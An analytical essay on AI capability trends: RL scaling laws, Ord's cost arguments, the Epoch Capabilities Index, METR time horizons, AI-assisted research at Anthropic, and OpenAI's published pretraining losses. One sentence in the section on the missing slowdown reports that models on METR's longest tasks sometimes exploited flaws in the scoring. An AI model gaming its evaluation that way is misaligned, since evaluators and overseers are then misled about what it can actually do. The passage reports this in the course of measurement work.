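The division between ceiling and efficiency is not strict, because a choice that raises the ceiling of a weak method may do little for a strong one. When Khatri and colleagues took the finished ScaleRL method and reversed one choice at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling, and even three repeats of the same run differed by up to about 2 points. Restoring DAPO's objective clearly hurt only efficiency, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. By the formula, that version needs 12 times the compute to go from 10% to 90% of its gain, compared with 9 times for ScaleRL.

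The ceiling also applies only to one model trained on one set of problems. A developer who reaches it can use a larger model, longer answers or new problems to get a new curve with a higher ceiling, so ScaleRL's 61% ceiling is not evidence of a limit to RL in general.

### Straight lines and plateaus

In 2026 two large companies reported that gains from RL had not flattened. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports accuracy rising linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, with steady gains on tasks the model hadn't trained on. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes similar gains over thousands of steps, starting from a model that had not been trained on any reasoning traces. After RL, the model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

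The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so results that follow a straight line may also fit an S-curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming flattened out. A company that sees a straight line therefore can't tell from the fit whether its next doubling of RL will improve the model as much as the last. Predictions were also much less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

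In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested RL scaling over a wider range, but with small programs that played two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. Game scores didn't extrapolate well, because the rewards in a game don't track learning smoothly. So they used Elo ratings, as in chess, comparing two programs on the same level and counting the one with the higher score as the winner. In Craftax, ten times the compute added about 224 points, which on the usual Elo scale means beating the program trained with less compute 78% of the time. Predictions held for up to 100 times more compute.

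Even so, Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. Within the overall trend for Craftax, they found a stretch where the best model size fell as compute rose. They connect this to a known problem in RL, in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning the others. If this can happen in a game, it can probably also happen with the far more varied tasks in a frontier model's RL stage.

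### How much of a run should be RL?

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. They used chess because repeatedly varying both stages with a large language model would be too expensive. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and ran RL on chess puzzles. A model got a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

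Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they found that performance followed

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

The function f gives the score at a fixed reference amount of RL compute, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in that compute. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the highest level of RL compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute also raised scores more for models that had pretrained on more games.

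Shen and colleagues used these formulas to find the best split of compute between pretraining and RL. RL's share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Starting RL after too little pretraining wasted compute. With more compute available, extra pretraining helped less, so it was better to put a larger share into RL.

Grok 4's half looks like a lot by that standard, but the percentages don't carry over to frontier models. Chess has a tiny vocabulary and perfectly checkable moves, and these budgets were far smaller than a frontier company's. The connection between the stages does seem to extend beyond chess, since Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text.

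### RL compared with longer answers

The best-known argument that gains from RL will run out came from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who published several analyses in autumn 2025. He started with the two charts that OpenAI had released with o1. Over a roughly hundredfold increase in compute on each chart, accuracy on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with test-time compute and from about 33% to 66% with RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord estimated that a gain requiring 100 times as much test-time compute would require 10,000 times as much RL compute.

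OpenAI's chart for o3 is consistent with this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. Ord's figure is a little high, but the slopes of the two RL charts still imply that a gain of 60 points would take about 4,000 to 7,000 times the compute.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Other researchers had estimated that a hundredfold increase in training compute, the old step from one GPT to the next, improves performance about as much as a thousandfold increase in test-time compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute for the same gain, matching that step would take a million times more RL compute. Ord calculated that scaling up Grok 4's RL training by that much would use five years of the world's electricity.

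This is a serious objection to relying on RL alone, but the exchange rate comes from one company's models and one mathematics contest. The slope can also change, since Khatri and colleagues made it steeper with better methods and Shen and colleagues did so with more pretraining.

RL can also be worth its cost on Ord's own figures, because a company pays for RL once and for longer answers every time. He estimates that ten times the RL is worth about as much as three times the tokens per answer. If RL already makes up half the cost of a run, ten times the RL adds 4.5 times the original training cost, while tripling the length of every answer adds twice the original serving cost. More RL is therefore cheaper if the company spends more than 2.25 times as much on serving the model as it did on training it. For a run that cost $490 million, that threshold is $1.1 billion. OpenAI spent roughly $8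 billion on serving its models in 2025. Another tenfold increase in RL would raise the threshold to about $11 billion, which only a few companies could expect to pass with a single model.

### Where the gains of reasoning models came from

Ord also argued that RL mostly helps by making long answers useful. Epoch AI had attributed half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gains to training and half to extra thinking, but the training half included some of the effect of longer answers. Ord corrected for this by plotting the newer model's scores against answer length and reading off its score at the older model's length. The difference between that score and the older model's actual score is the gain from RL at a fixed length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

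| Test | Gain at fixed length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This comparison is better than Epoch AI's, though it also assumes that the newer model was built on the older one. On some tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers were up to 30 times as long.

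However, the split understates RL's contribution, because without RL the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens. GPT-4o gained only 4 points on AIME from voting among 64 answers, so extra compute does little for a model that hasn't been trained to use it. The two gains depend on each other, which makes any division between them somewhat arbitrary.

The table also covers only the first step to a reasoning model, and later steps produced larger gains at a fixed answer length. By Ord's own reading of OpenAI's charts, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 for the same score, and o3 about three times as many as GPT-5. That is roughly a ninefold reduction in tokens per answer from o1 to GPT-5, though better base models may have contributed.

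Developers can also train for short answers directly. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalized it for thinking time. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further. Cursor trained Composer 1.5 to think very little about easy problems and to keep going on hard ones.

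The price per answer at a fixed level of ability has fallen fast for these and other reasons, including cheaper chips. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 beat the first o3's lower-compute score on ARC-AGI-1 for about a fortieth of the price per puzzle. A company still pays more if it wants the best possible answer from a given model.

### One bit per attempt

Ord also argued, for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that RL provides at most one bit of information per pass-or-fail attempt, which is far less information per token than pretraining provides. The gap widens as tasks get longer. A model working as an agent on a task that takes a person an hour or two might write a million tokens before it receives a pass or fail.

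Even one bit is the best case. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. That is 1 bit if p is 50%, 0.47 if it is 10%, and only 0.08 if it is 1% or 99%. This is awkward for companies that want to make a model extremely reliable, because the closer it gets, the less each attempt teaches it.

Developers can get more information from each attempt. ScaleRL permanently drops problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time. Partial scores can carry more than one bit of information, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits. Distillation from specialist models, which DeepSeek used for V4, provides guidance on every token.

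The number of bits a model learns from is also a poor guide to how much it improves. At one bit each, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers provided less than a megabyte, while V3's pretraining provided more than 5 terabytes at 3 bits per token. Yet RL raised the model's accuracy on AIME fivefold. This makes sense if RL mainly selects among methods the model learned in pretraining, since choosing a method takes much less information than learning one.

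Ord accepts that RL works, but he suspects that because it provides little information, it makes a model very good at the tasks it is trained on and does less for everything else. A study by Cheng and colleagues offers some support. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems helped with programming but not with everything. Meta's gains on unseen tasks are evidence against Ord's view, but Meta doesn't say how different those tasks were from the ones in training.

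Long tasks also slow training in a way that more chips can't easily fix. ScaleRL's longest run took 7,400 steps, and the method lets training get at most 8 steps ahead of the chips that generate answers. If each attempt took a day, 7,400 steps would take at least 925 days. To train models for projects lasting days or weeks, companies will need to train on unfinished work, use far fewer steps or rely on skills carrying over from shorter tasks.

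### Ord's forecast

In October 2025, Ord expected that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would soon use as much compute for RL as for pretraining. He thought another tenfold increase in RL compute might bring one more jump in reasoning, but that further increases would be expensive. Because he believed that growth in pretraining had already stalled, he expected increases in compute to bring less progress, with more of that progress coming from paying for longer answers.

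Broad measures of AI ability rose faster in 2026 than before, and AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. Some of this progress came from more test-time compute, as Ord predicted. Muse Spark, for example, reached 58% on Humanity's Last Exam in a mode that runs several agents at once. But the companies don't publish how much compute they use for RL, so it's impossible to tell from these results whether RL reached the limit he described.

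His arithmetic was right, but his assumption about pretraining was weak. Meta rebuilt its pretraining methods and found it could match its earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. OpenAI also trained a new base model for GPT-5.5. If RL gets expensive but pretraining improves, a company can move money back to pretraining, and the better base model also makes its RL more productive.

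Cursor did much the same after Composer 1.5. For Composer 2, it took Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and continued pretraining it on code before starting RL. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush writes that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL. Composer 2.5 used the same open model. According to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, the company is now working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total compute.

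## The faster rise in measured ability since 2024

If reasoning models became the main source of progress, measured ability should have started rising at a different rate when they arrived in late 2024. Most benchmarks can't show this, because GPT-4 would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for today's models. Two measures cover the whole period: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and the time horizon from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Both began rising faster during 2024, but the timing is an imperfect match for the arrival of reasoning models.

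### How the ECI and the time horizon work

The ECI draws on 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − difficulty)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 should score 12%, one with 140 should score 50%, and one with 150 should score 88%. This relationship lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 has an ability of 126, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has an ability of 162.

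METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the other measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

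The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people. METR's professionals start each task without background specific to it, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### The breaks in 2024

Epoch AI took the best ECI score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The lines fit best with the break at April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards, almost twice as fast. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Growth in the time horizon sped up by a smaller amount, 40%, and slightly later, in October 2024.

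METR reports growth as the time it takes the horizon to double. In January 2026 it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured many models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for both sets.

| Models included | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days amounts to 3.6-fold growth in a year, compared with about 17-fold for doubling every 89 days. Growth has been faster in recent years on both sets of tasks, but how much faster depends on the tasks. The expanded set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth since 2023 look steeper although the models hadn't changed.

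### Which curve fits best?

Progress might also have sped up gradually. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight curves, including a single straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. One option used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date and checked how well it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

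It did this for the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a programming test. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of the speedup.

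WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on working under such restrictions. If so, that would support RL as the cause of the speedup elsewhere. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

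In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the ECI trends to 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, which is about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

### Did reasoning training cause the speedup?

Epoch AI's estimated break in April 2024 came five months before o1-preview's release, and even the end of its interval, August 19, was more than three weeks before the release. This gap is weaker evidence against a link to reasoning models than it seems, because Epoch AI's first method forces the two lines to meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the best-fitting line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the new level.

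The scores of ordinary models raise a more serious problem. The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 data to compare the best model at the start of each period with the best at the end.

| Period | Kind of model | First and last model | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2024 | Ordinary | GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 |
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Ordinary | Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 | 11 |
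| September 2024 to June 2026 | Reasoning | o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 | 15 |

The average of 6 points a year for ordinary models combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. In the fast year, those models improved about three-quarters as quickly as reasoning models did later. More than half of that year's gain had occurred by late September 2024, less than two weeks after o1-preview's release.

Some of the contrast may be noise, since GPT-4's true score could be anywhere from 121 to 130. Later ordinary models may also have learned from reasoning models. For example, OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.5 partly on text from o1. Even so, reasoning training can't have been the only cause of the speedup, because better data and ordinary post-training had already helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtake GPT-4.

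OpenAI's models are the best evidence that reasoning training contributed a lot. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, say OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, OpenAI gained 21 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5 without a new base model. Epoch AI thinks o3 was more likely built on GPT-4.1, which doesn't write a long chain of thought but scored almost 9 points more than GPT-4o. In that case, nearly half of the 18-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 could have come from the better base model. The remaining 9.5 points would still be over a year's progress at the older rate.

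Both measures also emphasize the kind of work that RL improves most. Epoch AI points out that the measures showing faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole. AI progress may therefore have sped up less on work that is hard to check.

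A point on the ECI isn't necessarily worth the same everywhere on the scale. Under the formula, going from 126 to 136 multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by as much as going from 152 to 162, but the two improvements aren't necessarily equally useful. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suspects that the index tends to produce straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. Growth in the time horizon, which is measured in human working time, sped up as well, so uneven units probably don't explain the whole change.

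### OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2025

In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and attributed the industry's 2024 speedup to OpenAI. OpenAI's models improved so quickly that for a while they set nearly all the records, so a chart of the best models mostly showed OpenAI's progress. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

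Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check.

| Company | Period | First and last model | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to April 2026 | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | 16 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 to September 2025 | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | 22 |

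The timing matches nostalgebraist's account, and Anthropic's 1.7-fold speedup is close to the claimed doubling. OpenAI's speedup looks far larger than twofold, but the company's slow early rate depends heavily on GPT-4's uncertain score.

These dates matter because many people attribute the speedup of late 2025 to AI agents helping with AI research. Nobody offered that explanation for 2024, since the agents of the time weren't good enough. If reasoning models had doubled the industry's pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the best scores should now be rising about four times as fast as they originally did. But nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company, and suggests that Anthropic's may be the same gain from RL, arriving a year later.

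Anthropic's scores are compatible with this. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 7.5 points higher than its predecessor from four months earlier. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's models gained only another 5 points. This pattern might appear if the company taught its models to reason in early 2025 but didn't greatly expand RL until later that year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published its RL compute.

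### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The main evidence for the rival explanation comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

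METR based this mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. It found that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the speedup to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that the AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

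METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, and it guesses that AI assistance currently accounts for about 80% of it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when Anthropic's break occurred. So RL or something else could have started the speedup, and AI assistance could have kept it going.

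Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. As dprkay notes, one Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation.

A larger model may account for some of the change. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above its Opus line, and dprkay found that METR's chart also fits a one-off jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Such a jump could come from a larger pretraining run, even if compute didn't grow faster over the long term. But METR's analysis suggests a jump isn't the whole explanation, because the rate of progress changed too.

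Compute for experiments is another candidate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labor includes work by both people and AI. Doubling progress through labor alone would take 3.5 times as much labor. If research compute doubles too, doubling labor is enough, and compute then accounts for 45% of the improvement. Hiring accounts for a further share, so Tadepalli puts AI's contribution below half. The dispute is partly about how to assign credit, though. He expects a company to buy the extra compute because AI has made its researchers more productive, which would make AI an indirect cause of compute's share as well.

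OpenAI's experience gives more reason for doubt. According to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), its researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November 2026 as in July and changed far more lines of code, but the number of experiments per researcher hardly rose. If experiments limit progress, the extra code may not have sped it up much. But researchers may be running better experiments, which a count wouldn't show.

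AI assistance could also explain why Anthropic sped up first, so a difference between companies doesn't settle the question. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI was helping Anthropic's engineers more than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's internal models were better at the work and the company had adapted to them better.

A better test is whether OpenAI speeds up again. If large-scale RL gives each company a single boost, OpenAI has already had that boost, but AI assistance should give it a second one. OpenAI's best score rose from 161.7 in April 2026 to about 174 in November, or around 22 points a year, compared with 16 before. That favors nostalgebraist's critics. But seven months is short, the April score could be off by about 3 points either way, and the newer models also had better pretraining. AI-assisted research and better pretraining may both have contributed,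 and the evidence doesn't separate their effects.

### The slowdown that didn't come

Several people, including Toby Ord in October 2025, expected progress to slow once RL took up a large share of training compute. GPT-5 Pro then had the highest ECI score, at 150.3. If progress had returned to the ordinary models' rate of 6 points a year, the best score would have been about 157 in November 2026. Epoch AI reported that month that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, roughly tied with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169.

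The best score therefore rose by about 22 points a year after Ord's forecast. Even the trend for reasoning models had implied a lower figure. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended to November 12, gives 168 (90% interval 164.5 to 174), so Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of the range. There is no sign yet of a fall since then. Anthropic has since mentioned an internal model that scores about 7 points more than Fable 5.2 on the AECI, and a commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) called this result on trend.

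The time horizon can no longer help answer this question. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of METR's 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more have measured human times; the rest have estimates. On the longest tasks, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes as illegitimate, for example because a model had exploited a flaw in the scoring.

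The forecasts were wrong about measured ability, but their reasoning about RL compute may still be right. RL's share of training compute may well have stopped growing, and dprkay doubts it could double again. Companies could still get more from the same compute by training models on better tasks. In 2025 Redwood Research published an argument that better tasks and practice environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024.

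Better base models could also have made up for slower gains from RL. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's published pretraining losses have been falling much faster since early 2026, and that this speedup is larger than the ECI's.

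## OpenAI's pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham based their estimate on figures that OpenAI had kept secret until two days earlier. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the loss, the quantity that pretraining is meant to reduce, for OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. All the models were measured on the same text, which was taken from OpenAI's own code and held out of training. For the previous two years, outsiders without these figures had argued about OpenAI's pretraining from prices, chip counts and benchmark scores.

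| Model | Release | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5's | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
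| Unreleased model | – | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

GPT-4's base model had a perplexity of 2.48, which means it was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among about two and a half equally likely ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's perplexity is 2.14. The difference compounds from token to token. Over 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, the newer base model typically gives the actual text about 3 million times the probability that GPT-4's did, because e^(100 × 0.149) is about 3 million.

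The average also includes many tokens that any decent model gets right, such as closing brackets and names that appeared a line earlier. If four-fifths of the tokens are like this, and both models give them a probability of 98%, then on the remaining fifth GPT-4 would be as uncertain as if it were picking from 87 equally likely tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra as if it were picking from 41.

### The flat years

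In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Over the same period, OpenAI's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 126 to 155. The speedup that nostalgebraist traced to OpenAI in 2024 therefore happened while the company's base models barely improved at predicting its code.

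This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's gains came from something other than lower pretraining loss. It is much weaker evidence of what pretraining could have achieved, because OpenAI was mostly not making its base models larger. If Kourabi and Patel are right that GPT-4o was the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, part of the line is flat because these models share a base.

Pretraining can also improve without lowering the loss if the model gets smaller. GPT-4o was perhaps four to eight times smaller than GPT-4. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.35, cutting a model's parameters to a quarter raises the part of the loss due to its limited size by 62%. A smaller model that predicts as well as GPT-4 must have been trained on more or better text, or with better methods. OpenAI used that improvement to lower prices and speed up answers, which a chart of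 loss by release date can't show.

GPT-4.5's pretraining loss helps show whether the model improved as much as its extra compute should have made it, which benchmark scores left unclear. Using seven to ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but another increase of about ten times lowered it by only 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

Some slowing was to be expected, since GPT-4 had less avoidable loss left to remove. One model has reached a loss of 0.732 on this code, so an ideal predictor's loss can't be higher, and GPT-4's avoidable loss was at least 0.178. Ten times the compute should remove about a third of that, or at least 0.059. By the same formula, a fall of 0.034 should take at most three and a half times the compute. Epoch AI's low estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, which it seems to have inferred from benchmark scores, was also about three times GPT-4's.

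GPT-4.5 probably fell short of the published scaling laws. OpenAI's staff said the model matched their projection, which could also be true if OpenAI's scaling law for its own code is flatter than the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to smaller models and other text. A shortfall would also fit the team's remark that data had become a constraint. But the shortfall is uncertain because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and a small error in correcting for that would be enough to explain the gap.

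### The fall in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, released in February 2026. At first the decline only brought it back, with GPT-5.5, to about the level GPT-4.5 had reached fourteen months earlier. The loss then fell by roughly 0.115 in the seven months to GPT-6.2 Astra. A drop of about the same size, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5, had taken 27 months.

This drop in loss shows that pretraining was not exhausted. Toby Ord assumed in October 2025 that growth in pretraining had stalled, and he was right about the OpenAI models then on sale. But the loss could not have dropped this much within a year if a shortage of text had made further improvement impossible, as some people took Ilya Sutskever to mean.

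Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted loss against release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break is in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before it and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. Techkoll, a Swedish technology news site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

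The ratio is this uncertain mainly because the earlier slope is so close to zero. If the loss had been falling by 0.032 a year before the break, the ratio would be about 5, and at 0.012 a year it would be 13. The steep line also covers less than ten months of releases. A safer claim is that the loss fell by a few hundredths a year at most before the break, and then by more than a tenth in under a year.

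The pace in 2026 also has a precedent. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 four months apart, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them. Release dates are only a loose guide to when a company trained its models, but the early trend line clearly averages one quick drop with a long flat stretch. The "seven times faster than before" figure therefore mostly compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI was putting its effort elsewhere.

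### What caused it

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI went back to larger runs. *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, a post by Vellum, which sells tools for building AI products, describes GPT-6 Astra's training run as OpenAI's largest, using more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas. If each chip is as fast as 2.5 H100s, 100,000 of them running for 100 days would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around four times what GPT-4.5 probably used.

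Under the 2020 scaling law, four times the compute would lower a loss of 0.876 to about 0.82. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, so on these assumptions larger runs explain only about half of the fall. The assumptions are rough, since the run may have lasted longer or used many more chips, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have had a larger run than GPT-6 Astra. Still, better data and methods probably contributed, since OpenAI had not put its full effort behind a new flagship base model since GPT-4.5.

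The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, combines the two causes. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its data centers kept growing. Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI then had far more chips than its last large run had needed, and could make several larger runs in quick succession. Outside estimates put the biggest runs at three to four months, and five or six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, so the schedule is possible, especially if the runs overlapped.

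gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but calls it the explanation to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It has the advantage of using only things that people already knew before the figures came out. It also makes a prediction. A backlog can be cleared only once, so if catching up was the main cause, the loss should soon fall more slowly, at a pace set by new research and new chips.

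Another possible explanation is that AI systems are now helping to improve pretraining, in which case the fall in loss could continue or get steeper. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. OpenAI's published losses don't show whether the fall came from AI assistance or ordinary research, and the company hasn't published the plot of loss against training FLOP that Raschka asked for.

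### Is the drop real?

Several of the doubts concern the test itself. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of text. But chance error probably doesn't explain the drop in loss, because every model is tested on the same text, and an unusually easy sample would lower all the losses together. If the test had only 20,000 tokens, and two models' losses on a single token typically differed by 1, the chance error in the average difference would be 1/√20,000, or about 0.007. The loss fell by 0.115 from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Tokens from the same file aren't independent, so the true error would be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to produce the whole drop.

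The test's narrowness is a bigger concern than its small size. OpenAI's code has its own conventions and relies heavily on certain libraries, so a model can get better at predicting it without getting better at predicting anything else. If OpenAI collected the code recently, its own models may have written part of it, and newer models might predict such text unusually well. Using private code does avoid the problem of memorized text, as the GPT-4.5 team intended.

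Ord raised the related objection that recent models train on more code than older ones did, so a test on code would exaggerate their general improvement. To check this, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. He used three datasets for each kind of text, all from after the models' training data ended. The three measures agreed closely, and his results on how ability relates to loss hardly depended on which one he used. He concluded that the objection doesn't matter much.

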